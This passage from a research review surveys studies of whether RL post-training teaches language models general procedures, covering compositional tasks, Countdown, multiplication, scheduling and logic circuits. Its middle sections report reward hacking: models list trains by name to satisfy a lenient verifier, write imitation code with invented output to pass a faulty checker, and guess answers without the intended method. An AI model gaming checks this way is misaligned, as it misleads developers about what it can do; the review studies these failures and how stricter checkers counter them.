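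### Repeating, switching and combining

A long task can be hard because it has many steps, because it requires several kinds of step, or because a step depends on results from much earlier. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these difficulties using data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

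One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on composed tasks, with the same number of updates and a reward for the final answer only. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Length means the size of the starting structure for single operations and the number of operations for composed tasks.

Both kinds of training helped on tasks that repeat one operation, but training on single operations produced only marginal gains on composed tasks. Accuracy also fell much faster as the number of operations increased than as the structure got larger. A model may therefore handle a large list well but make mistakes when it has to update the list many times.

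On tasks that mixed insertions and deletions, training on composed tasks clearly helped, but training on single operations gave little or no benefit. The same was true of two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One explanation is that single-operation training covers only the starting states the researchers chose, whereas a model working through a long task must handle the states its own earlier steps produce.

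The models struggled most when a step depended on distant earlier ones. This was tested by having them build a segment tree, which stores summaries of longer and longer stretches of a list. To compute each summary, the model has to find and combine the summaries of two shorter stretches from different places in its working, rather than just update its latest result. All the models were nearly perfect at the individual operations, but on the whole task, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as problems got longer. Training on whole tasks worked much better, though accuracy still dropped steeply with length.

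Outcome rewards on whole tasks improved all three abilities, but combining distant results remained the least reliable of them at greater lengths. On the mixed tasks, He and colleagues also trained a model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by a program. It did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer problems, where the RL model held up better.

### Larger Countdown puzzles

Unlike in the earlier tasks, the steps in Countdown are not known in advance, and the model has to find them. Each puzzle gives several numbers and a target, and the model must reach the target by using each number once and combining them with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

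In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers. The reward was 0.9 for a correct expression plus 0.1 for the right format. They then tested the models on puzzles with five or six numbers, sampling 32 attempts at each puzzle.

| Model | Numbers | Pass@32 | Average accuracy | All 32 attempts correct |
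|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5 | 68% | 36% | 13% |
| 3B | 5 | 68% | 39% | 12% |
| 7B | 5 | 75% | 46% | 15% |
| 1.5B | 6 | 41% | 10% | 0% |
| 3B | 6 | 45% | 18% | 2% |
| 7B | 6 | 45% | 17% | 2% |

(The figures for the 7B model come from its best checkpoints, since its performance declined later in training.)

Before RL, pass@32 on five-number puzzles was between 2% and 8%, so the models improved on puzzles larger than any in training. But pass@32 doesn't show how unreliable they were. The 1.5B model solved 41% of six-number puzzles at least once, yet only 10% of its attempts were right. Even on the puzzles it solved, about three quarters of its attempts failed. A model almost five times larger had a slightly higher pass@32 on six-number puzzles.

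The obvious general algorithm for Countdown is to try every expression. For four numbers, Park and colleagues count 96 distinct patterns, which allow up to 2,304 expressions once the numbers are filled in. Training responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so none could contain the whole search, and the reward could not reinforce it. With six numbers there are about 2.5 million expressions. The models must therefore solve these puzzles largely by guessing well where to look, so their successes are better evidence of useful heuristics than of a general algorithm.

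Some expressions were also much harder for the models than others. The models first learned balanced ones, such as (A + B) × (C − D), in which each half uses two numbers. Expressions with the complicated part on the right, such as A / (B − C/D), were usually the last to become reliable. When the final step was a division, the 1.5B model's four-number answers were correct 88% of the time if balanced, 77% if the left side was more complex and 61% if the right side was. The ranking was the same with five numbers, and larger models had smaller gaps. Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to looking ahead, because the model has to write "A /" before it writes the expression that makes the division work. A procedure that evaluated every expression before submitting it would be equally reliable for all shapes.

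However, the models did more than fill in whole templates from training. When the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles, the 1.5B model still learned to use them correctly. It could evidently recombine parts it had practised in other expressions.

### Longer multiplications

Schoolbook multiplication is a general algorithm that is described many times in most language models' training data. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to multiply numbers of a single length, in separate runs for four, five and six digits. After every run, the model could solve some problems with numbers of up to nine digits, although multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products, compared with 16 for two four-digit numbers. As with their smaller model, accuracy dropped sharply on much longer numbers.

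Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more detail about the decline in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, in either order, using RL or imitation of worked solutions that included checking and retrying. They then tested each model on 100 problems of each size. The last column below roughly estimates how often the RL model would have to get a single-digit product wrong to produce its overall accuracy, assuming independent errors.

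| Digits | Single-digit products | Before training | Imitation | RL | Implied error per product, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 | 15 | 5% | 94% | 92% | 0.6% |
| 3 × 6 | 18 | 1% | 49% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 3 × 7 | 21 | 4% | 4% | 72% | 1.6% |
| 3 × 8 | 24 | 3% | 1% | 53% | 2.6% |
| 3 × 9 | 27 | 1% | 0% | 34% | 3.9% |

The training problems needed 20 single-digit products, and even the largest test problems did not need many more. The imitation model still lost almost half its accuracy on 3 × 6 problems, which need fewer products than the training problems but contain a longer number. The RL model remained accurate with six-digit numbers, but its accuracy fell on longer ones. At a constant error rate of 0.6% per product, it would have solved about 85% of the 3 × 9 problems instead of 34%. Accuracy therefore fell mainly because each step was less reliable with longer numbers, not because there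 were more steps.

Part of RL's advantage came from the model checking its own answers. Zhao and colleagues estimated how often each model's first attempt was right and how often it rejected a wrong one. The RL model's first attempts fell from about 80% correct on the easiest problems to under 20% on the hardest, but it kept rejecting 40% to 60% of its wrong answers. A model that is right 20% of the time, retries half of its wrong answers and keeps all its right ones reaches 33% accuracy, close to the 34% observed. The imitation model almost stopped rejecting wrong answers on the larger problems. RL thus seems to have taught the model a way of checking that carries over to longer numbers better than its multiplication does.

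### Telling a missing algorithm from unreliable execution

Suppose a model trained on problems of up to 10 steps solves 90% of the 10-step ones. If it has a general procedure and makes errors at a constant rate per step, it should solve 81% of 20-step problems and 35% of 100-step problems. A graph of the logarithm of its accuracy against problem length would be a straight line that continues past 10 steps. A model that had only memorized patterns of up to 10 steps would do no better than guessing on 11-step problems.

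Multiplication accuracy does start to fall more steeply soon after the numbers become longer than any in training. That counts against a procedure that treats every digit alike, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks one. One error can cause others, as happened with the running totals, and some long responses may hit the token limit.

A better test is to start the model partway through a long problem, with all the earlier work done correctly. If it continues correctly, its failures on the full problem were probably execution errors. The largest models that Sinha and colleagues studied passed a test of this kind at turn 100. If a model fails even from a correct starting point, but only beyond the training lengths, it probably never learned what to do at those lengths.

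The 1.5B model's failures on six-number Countdown were concentrated on particular puzzles. With the same 10% chance of solving every puzzle on each attempt, it would have solved 97% of them within 32 attempts (pass@32), but it solved 41%. If the failures came only from random arithmetic slips, they would fall in different places each time, and the model should solve almost every puzzle with enough attempts. Some puzzles are harder to search than others, but occasional slips can't explain a gap that large.

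## Can a model earn the reward without learning the intended method?

Accuracy on longer problems is only indirect evidence of a model's method. For more direct evidence, researchers can choose a task with a known sound method, reward only the result, and check the model's answers and working for signs of that method. In three such experiments, models either earned reward without the intended method or used a sound method on familiar problems but stopped using it on harder ones.

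### Schedules and rising sequences

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two problems with exact textbook solutions. In activity scheduling, the model has to pick the largest set of activities that don't overlap. The textbook method sorts the activities by end time, then goes down the list and takes each one that starts no earlier than the last chosen one ends. The table applies it to one of their examples, which has five activities:

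| Activity, sorted by end time | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 to 06:14 | Take |
| 1 | 06:09 to 07:24 | Skip, because it starts before 5 ends |
| 2 | 07:13 to 08:23 | Take |
| 3 | 07:29 to 09:28 | Skip, because it starts before 2 ends |
| 4 | 08:24 to 10:18 | Take |

The answer is three activities.

The other problem is finding the longest increasing subsequence. Given a list such as 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the model has to pick as many numbers as possible that increase from left to right, and it can skip numbers. The best choice is 335, 452, 606, so the length is 3. A textbook method goes through the list and computes, for each number, the length of the longest increasing sequence that ends there. If there are no smaller numbers to its left, that length is 1. Otherwise, it is one more than the largest length computed for those smaller numbers. Here the lengths are 1, 1, 1,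 2 and 3, and the largest is the answer.

Every problem had between 5 and 16 rows and only one best solution, so Alam and Rastogi could score the number and the exact selection separately. They scored the most common answer among 256 attempts. On scheduling test problems, training with a reward for the number alone raised the model's accuracy from 24% to about 68% for the number of activities and from 0.4% to 34% for the exact selection.

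On the subsequence problem, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only short answers. It got the length right on 58% of test problems but the subsequence right on only about 8%. A model that had found the subsequence could count its members, so the reward evidently reinforced some way of estimating the length without finding the subsequence. Estimates can be right fairly often because only a few small whole numbers are plausible lengths.

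A small bonus for writing out some reasoning kept the responses long but didn't get the model to use the intended method again. Nearly all the responses now contained Python code, compared with 35% of the base model's, but the model didn't work through the code to reach its answer.

Rewarding the exact selection helped much more. The share of correct subsequences rose to 42% and the share of correct schedules to 72%. But the working shown in the scheduling responses still didn't follow the textbook method. Models often began by listing the activities in an order they said was sorted, and even after training with the exact-selection reward, only about 2% of responses had the order right. Alam and Rastogi extracted these lists by pattern matching, which succeeded on more than 84% of the trained models' responses, so missing lists can't explain most of the failures.

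Still, the problem doesn't require a perfect sort. Swapping activities 3 and 4 in the example makes the sort wrong but leads to the same schedule. A model could also skip the sort and repeatedly pick the compatible activity that ends first, which is just as sound. The 2% figure shows that the written sort usually doesn't produce the schedule, but it doesn't show what method the model uses instead.

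When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only a correct sort, the model began to submit the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. After 30 such updates, switching to a reward for the right number no longer improved the model, even on its training problems. A reward that combined the sort, the number and the selection restored accuracy but didn't improve the sorting.

### What a regression can show

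Alam and Rastogi also tried to identify the rule behind the subsequence answers. They computed features of each list, such as its length, its spread and how often a number is larger than the one before it, and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the model's answer from them. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was between 0.74 and 0.87 for the RL-trained models, depending on the reward, and about 0 for the base model. They took this as a sign that RL amplifies "systematic heuristics".

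The inference is doubtful because several of the features come close to solving the problem and so can reveal the true answer. One feature builds a rising sequence greedily and can replace its last number up to twice. On the example list, it would replace 797 with 476 and 476 with 335, then add 452 and 606, reaching the correct length of 3.

Other features come from patience sorting, a fast exact method for the same problem. It keeps track of the smallest number that can end a rising sequence of each length. In the example, those numbers are 335, 452 and 606, and their count, 3, is the answer. Alam and Rastogi left out the count to avoid revealing the answer, but they included the mean, standard deviation, interquartile range and slope of these numbers. If L numbers are evenly spaced, their standard deviation divided by their slope is √((L² − 1)/12), so these two features are enough to calculate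 L. In the example, the standard deviation is about 111 and the slope is 135.5, which gives L ≈ 3.01. A random forest can't divide one feature by another directly, but it can approximate the relationship.

A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore also have a high R². The results partly support this. The models that got the length right on 58%, 63% and 70% of problems had R² values of 0.74, 0.78 and 0.84, so the more accurate models were also more predictable. But the model with the bonus for written reasoning had the highest R², 0.87, and about the same accuracy as the 58% model.

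Comparing R² with the base model's doesn't show whether RL taught the model a heuristic either. If a model gives different answers to the same problem on different attempts, no feature of the problem can predict the differences. RL made the answers more consistent, which would raise R² whichever method the model had learned. A useful control would be to test whether the same features predict the true answers, or which wrong answer the model gives, but Alam and Rastogi report neither test. The model gave the correct length 58% of the time but a correct subsequence only 8% of the time, which is better evidence for a heuristic than the regression is.

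### A method that disappears on harder problems

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) found a failure that involved no shortcut. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the Python code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and one of the function's outputs. They rewarded the model mainly for finding inputs that produce that output. The functions are many-to-one, so an output can have several correct inputs.

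One of the test functions replaces each digit with its distance from the next digit, wrapping round at the end. Suppose the output is 2130 and the model tries 5 as the first digit of the input. The last distance is 0, so the fourth digit must also be 5. The third digit is 3 away from that, so it is 2 or 8. The second must be 2 away from the first and 1 away from the third, which leaves 5325 and 5785 as solutions. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative is enumeration, in which the model guesses complete strings and checks them one at a time.

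Training used 18 functions, outputs of four to six digits and a request for two solutions. On six new functions with the same settings, the model reached about 91% accuracy and used derivation in 85% of its responses. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder in four ways:

- **More answers:** the model had to find three to six solutions.
- **Longer outputs:** the outputs had six to ten digits.
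- **Both:** the model had to find more solutions for longer outputs.
- **Length change:** new functions produced outputs one digit longer or shorter than their inputs.

Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more answers. On the other three sets, the share of responses that used derivation fell below 50%, and accuracy on the length-change problems was 6%. In most failures, the model kept trying digits until it ran out of tokens.

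The remedy was to use one-to-one functions, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit, in half of the training problems. Each output of these functions has exactly one correct input, so these problems resemble the test problems less than the original training problems do. Even so, over three pairs of runs, average derivation on the length-change problems rose from 48% to 93% and accuracy from 5% to 22%. Adding more many-to-one functions instead didn't help, so greater variety doesn't explain the gain.

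Using derivation more often explains only part of the improvement. Even if all of the original model's correct answers came from derivation, only about 11% of its derivations succeeded. At that rate, using derivation 93% of the time would give an accuracy of about 10%, but the actual accuracy was 22%. Unless the original model happened to use derivation on the harder problems, training on one-to-one functions must also have made derivation more reliable. The repaired model still failed on most length-change problems, even though it nearly always used derivation.

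### Bits per step

Pang and Wang explain the advantage of derivation in terms of information. Finding a solution among N candidates, of which S are correct, requires log₂(N/S) bits. In the example, 14 of the 10,000 four-digit strings produce 2130, so the model needs about 9.5 bits. Ruling out one wrong string provides about 0.00014 bits. Working out that the fourth digit equals the first rules out nine tenths of the strings, which provides 3.3 bits. If a response has room for T steps and each provides at most b bits, it can succeed reliably only if T × b is at least the number of bits required. Each extra digit multiplies the number of strings by ten, so a response soon has too little room to enumerate them.

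The same calculation suggests why one-to-one functions help. A random four-digit guess is right about once in 700 tries when the output is 2130, but only once in 10,000 when the function is one-to-one. Guessing therefore earns less reward, while deriving the answer gets easier because there are no choices to make. Both effects widen the difference in success rate between the two methods, and GRPO responds to that difference.

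Pang and Wang also prove that training credits each token with how much it raises the model's chance of success, and that GRPO does the same on average with large groups. These results describe which method training strengthens on the training problems, but they don't predict which method the model will use on unfamiliar ones.

Two further experiments support the information argument. Pang and Wang cut the response limit in training from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, which leaves less room for guessing, and separately banned certain digits at certain positions, which makes correct strings rarer. Both changes led the model to use derivation more often. But when three quarters of the training problems were one-to-one, derivation was more common than with an even mixture, while accuracy was lower. The model made more arithmetic mistakes and sometimes gave fewer solutions than the problem required.

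### The judge and the token limit

Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labelled every response to produce the derivation figures. Its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 randomly chosen responses, so labelling mistakes can't account for the difference between 48% and 93%.

A bigger concern is that Pang and Wang counted responses that get stuck repeating themselves as enumeration, although the judge had a separate category for them. According to the judge's instructions, such a response may begin with a valid derivation. Some of the apparent switch to enumeration could therefore be derivations that got stuck in repetition. The test conditions may have made this more common, because the model always chose its most likely next token. Without randomness, a model that starts repeating itself has little chance of stopping before the 8,192-token limit.

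A probe provides some evidence that the model did choose a different method. Pang and Wang trained the probe to predict the label from the network's activity at the very start of its reasoning. For the original model, the probe beat a baseline based on how often each method appears for each function and test set, so the activity already carried information about the eventual label before the model had analysed the function. However, the baseline doesn't account for differences between individual problems, such as the length of the output. The probe may only have detected which problems were hard enough for the model to get stuck on.

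The result also depends on the base model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the ordinary problems after RL, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after just 20 updates. Pang and Wang excluded both because they could not study a change of method in either. On a different set of functions that were easier for Qwen2.5-7B, the original training generalized better to harder problems. The loss of a learned method may therefore be easiest to see when a task is near the limit of what a model can do.

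### Listing cases instead of stating the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a shortcut that is visible in the answer. Each problem describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and runs east, while train1 has a blue car and runs west, a suitable rule is that trains with a red car run east. The shortcut is to write that train0 runs east, which reproduces the labels without explaining them.

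A lenient checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels, so it accepts both. Helff and colleagues built a stricter checker that also renames the trains and cars and tests the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train0 no longer refers to any train. They tested models on 1,000 problems, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows how often an answer passed the lenient check but failed the strict one, and the share of hard problems each model solved under the strict check.

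| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% | 23.6% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 14.8% | 58.8% | 73.6% | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2% |
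| OLMo-3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-5 nano solved 99% of the basic problems using real rules and took no shortcuts, so it could evidently find simple rules. On hard problems, it used the shortcut in nearly three quarters of its answers, which suggests that it falls back on the shortcut when it can't find a rule. More reasoning led GPT-5 mini to use the shortcut more often, but also to solve more problems properly. Some of the lists were disguised as rules. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a formula that classified a train as eastbound if it contained any of several cars identified by name.

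Helff and colleagues found that eight models they classified as not trained with this kind of RL never used the shortcut, and concluded that it is specific to reward-trained models. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and the two groups also differ in ability, which weakens the comparison. RL doesn't always produce the shortcut, since OLMo-3 32B and a smaller OLMo-3 model never used it. OLMo-3.1, which had the same set-up but more RL, used it 13 times in 1,000 problems.

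### What a stricter checker changes

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train problems in the same way, except that one was trained with the lenient checker and the other with the strict one. For the model trained with the lenient checker, scores from both checkers rose together for about 250 updates. Then the lenient score kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and after 500 updates the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the model trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

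The strict checker thus removed the incentive to list trains by name, though there was only one run of each kind. It doesn't guarantee a good rule, because a model could still describe every eastbound train by the colours and sizes of its cars. That list contains no names, so renaming the trains wouldn't affect it.

A lenient checker can limit or destroy a model's accuracy as well as reward shortcuts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, it was accepting nearly every answer by about the 50th update, and accuracy levelled off below what accurate checking achieved. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model began writing imitation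 code with invented output. When it rejected correct answers in a particular format, training only slowed down. The checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict the outcome, since one pattern of errors caused a collapse while another with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

But stricter checking sometimes makes little difference. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, basing the reward on either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set (about 105 per task). The original tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points, and roughly half of the programs they wrongly rewarded contained real mistakes. Yet after 400 updates, the model trained with the larger set was only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the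 base model already wrote the same wrong programs.

The difference is probably how widely each shortcut applies. Listing trains by name works on every train problem, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on the next one. A faulty program that happens to pass three tests works only on its own task, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce a shortcut that works on other tasks. Zhang tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a shortcut that works on many tasks.

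Even an exact checker doesn't ensure that a model learns a better method. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. The explanation had to be a set of facts that guarantees the decision, but no longer does if any fact is removed. The model had up to 30 turns to query the policy about altered requests or check whether a set was sufficient. A program with access to every correct set scored the answers without error.

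In one run, RL led the model to stop querying altered requests and spend all 30 turns on sufficiency checks, but its accuracy on new requests only went from 53% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second run, accuracy fell to 6%. These two runs of 25 updates each show that an exact checker can fail to help, but they are too few to show that it usually does.

Developers can't always tell from the reward when a model has come to rely on a shortcut. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers can't identify which accepted answers are wrong from the training record alone, because accepted answers earn the same reward whether or not they are correct. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means, such as the renaming test of Helff and colleagues.

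### Having a method and using it

A model can fail on a problem because it never learned a suitable method or because it learned one but doesn't use it. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, separated these two causes by controlling which methods a model knew before RL. Their problems used arithmetic modulo 11 with relabelled numbers. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, a task suited to working forward. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, a task suited to undoing the operations one by one.

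One copy of a small Qwen model was taught to work forward, another to work backward, and a third to do both. Each scored about 80% on short problems. The copy that knew both methods chose between them at random, so it often chose badly. During RL that rewarded only the final answer on longer problems, it learned to match the method to the problem, and its score rose to at least 95%. The copies with one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%.

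An outcome reward can therefore teach a model when to use a method it already has. But the model learns this from the training problems, so its choices may not carry over to other problems. This could explain the results of Pang and Wang. Their model derived reliably on new functions when the outputs were short, so it had a working method, and derivation in principle works at any length. The method could be general even if the rule for choosing it is a heuristic that fits only problems like those in training. Retraining on one-to-one functions can't confirm this explanation, because it may have taught the model to derive better as well as more often.

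A more direct test is to leave the model unchanged and tell it which method to use. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) grouped a base model's solutions to mathematics problems by strategy and found five strategies that a short instruction could reliably bring about. Without an instruction, the model mostly used one strategy per problem. When all its first attempts failed, telling it to use the best alternative solved more problems than the same number of attempts with its usual strategy or with no instruction. Because this result relies on picking the best of several alternatives, a user who doesn't know which one to try should expect a smaller benefit. Still, a successful switch shows that the model could already carry out a method that worked.

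The results on the scheduling and subsequence problems suggest the opposite. Half of the prompts Alam and Rastogi used included a hint describing the textbook method, and the hints made no significant difference to accuracy. This is more consistent with a model that can't carry out the method than with one that can but doesn't use it. However, the training prompts contained the same hints, so a model that earned its reward another way could also have learned to ignore them.

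## Does reward build procedures that the base model lacked?

RL can teach a model to choose between methods it already has, but researchers disagree about whether RL can also produce a method that the base model lacked. Some argue that it only makes existing solutions more likely. If so, a model could get a general algorithm from RL only if pre-training had supplied one. Others argue that RL can combine familiar steps into new procedures. A new procedure isn't necessarily general, though, since it may work only on problems close to those in training.

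### When the base model catches up

The best-known evidence that RL only amplifies what the base model can already do comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. This can happen if RL makes a model reliable on some problems but unable to solve others that it used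 to solve occasionally.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what these RL models can do. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did raise pass@k at every k, so the limit doesn't come from the network's size. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually take a model past its base model's limit.

They also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL model's solutions to two competition problems, and found it about as likely to write them as its own more typical solutions. But their measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it can hide low probabilities on the few that matter. If a 1,000-token solution contained ten decisive tokens, each with a 1% chance, its perplexity would be only about 5% higher than if those ten were certain. Yet the base model's chance of getting all ten right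 would be one in 10²⁰.

### Rare, lucky or absent

Pass@k alone can't settle the dispute, partly because it counts lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the written solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Luck explains little of their result, because the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for five of six in the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case.

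A base model that scores zero at pass@1,024 may still have a rare solution that RL can amplify. If a method works once in 10,000 attempts, 1,024 attempts will miss it 90% of the time. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 128 problems before every update, or 1,024 in total. A method with a one-in-10,000 chance on every problem would succeed about once every ten updates, and each success would make the model more likely to use it again.

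Pass@k also measures only whether final answers are correct. If a base model and its RL version both solve a problem, the RL version may still have used a method that the base model lacked.

### Unequal budgets and familiar questions

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many reported gains from RL are unreliable. One problem is that the trained and base models may be given different numbers of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so comparing a trained model's pass@8 with a base model's pass@1 could show a gain of 47 points even if training had done nothing.

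They retested seven RL-trained models under uniform conditions. The largest change was for Open-RS3-1.5B, whose score on the 2024 AIME fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%. But of 14 scores, eight were lower than reported and six were higher. These results show that scores depend heavily on the test set-up, but not how much of RL's advantage over base models would disappear under uniform conditions.

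Models can also score better by attempting more questions, without becoming more accurate on the ones they attempt. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, compared with 63 for a reasoning model trained with RL. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%).

A model may also have seen the test questions in pre-training. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem's text and had them complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right final answer on 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older benchmark, but on none in the 2025 AIME. A Llama model scored 2.8% and 0%. The AIME problems are harder, which may explain part of Qwen's drop, but difficulty can't explain why Qwen did so much better than Llama on MATH-500.

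Memorized answers can bias the evidence in either direction. RL may appear to improve reasoning when it only makes a model recall answers more reliably. And a base model that has memorized an answer will probably produce it within a few hundred attempts, which makes the problem look solvable without RL. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, so memorization may have affected some of their results. However, they gave the base and RL-trained models the same number of attempts, and they found the same pattern with a Llama model and on programming problems, where it is hard to pass every test by luck.

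### Building shortcuts from known rules

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided these problems by inventing a small language in which a program can check every step. Each of its 20 letters expands into one or more longer strings, and each of those strings contracts into only one letter. They pre-trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the RL stage, the model had to contract a long string to a single letter. It earned a reward of 1 if its steps formed a connected chain ending in the right letter, even if some steps broke the rules.

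In one of their examples, dff contracts to b, ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a. A model can then reduce dffae to a in several valid ways:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Single contractions | dffae → bae → bc → a |
| With a "macro" | dffae → bae → a |
| With a parallel step | dffae → bc → a |

The macro bae → a combines two contractions into one step, with the second using the result of the first. The parallel step performs two independent contractions at once. Neither kind of step appeared in pre-training.

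The harder problems require such steps because the model has only 256 tokens and must write out the string before and after each step. A solution made of single contractions fits within the limit at level 1 but is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5.

Before RL, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts. It solved ten of the 16 at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL on problems from levels 1 to 3, it solved some problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

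At first, RL mainly made the model better at single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and overtook single contractions by about 12,500, while parallel steps appeared later. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had used earlier in training, so it was building up a stock of them and not just finding them by luck.

Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. It also led the model to try new kinds of steps, most of which were invalid.

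The experiment is good evidence that RL can build procedures the base model would almost never produce, but these procedures were limited. Each macro combines rules the model already knew, and the token limit made macros necessary. With more tokens, the pre-trained model might have solved some of the harder problems one contraction at a time, but it failed six of the 16 level-1 problems, whose single-step solutions fit within the limit. Each macro also applies to only one particular string, so the model may have learned a longer list of reliable rules rather than a general way of merging steps.

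The result also depended on pre-training. When Abdulsalam and colleagues made contractions less common in the pre-training data, RL never reliably produced macros. Restoring the number of contractions while preventing long runs of them didn't help. The model apparently needed to have seen such runs before RL could compress them.

### Compressing logic circuits

Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits to test whether a model can learn a macro, which combines several steps into one, as a general operation. For example, one gate might compute B ⊕ B and the next A ⊕ (B ⊕ B), where ⊕ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match. B ⊕ B is always 0, so the circuit reduces to A. Working in single steps removes one gate at a time, while a macro reduces the circuit to A at once.

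They replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and taught the model to remove single gates, without showing it any of the macros they later analysed. They then applied RL with a limit of 128 tokens. On the four levels where working in single steps would exceed that limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before RL, the model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. All of the trained model's solutions at these levels contained a valid macro, and none relied on an invalid step.

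The next table shows how often the trained model used each macro correctly on test circuits where the macro applied. X and Y can be any expression, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

| Macro | Needed during RL? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

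The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model must have learned operations rather than fixed strings. It also extended them to the third macro, which RL had never required. The first three macros each remove a part of the circuit that always has the same value. The fourth contains no such part, and neither of its gates simplifies alone, so there are no single-gate steps to compress. The model did not discover the new law of logic that the fourth macro would have required.

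### From single functions to compositions

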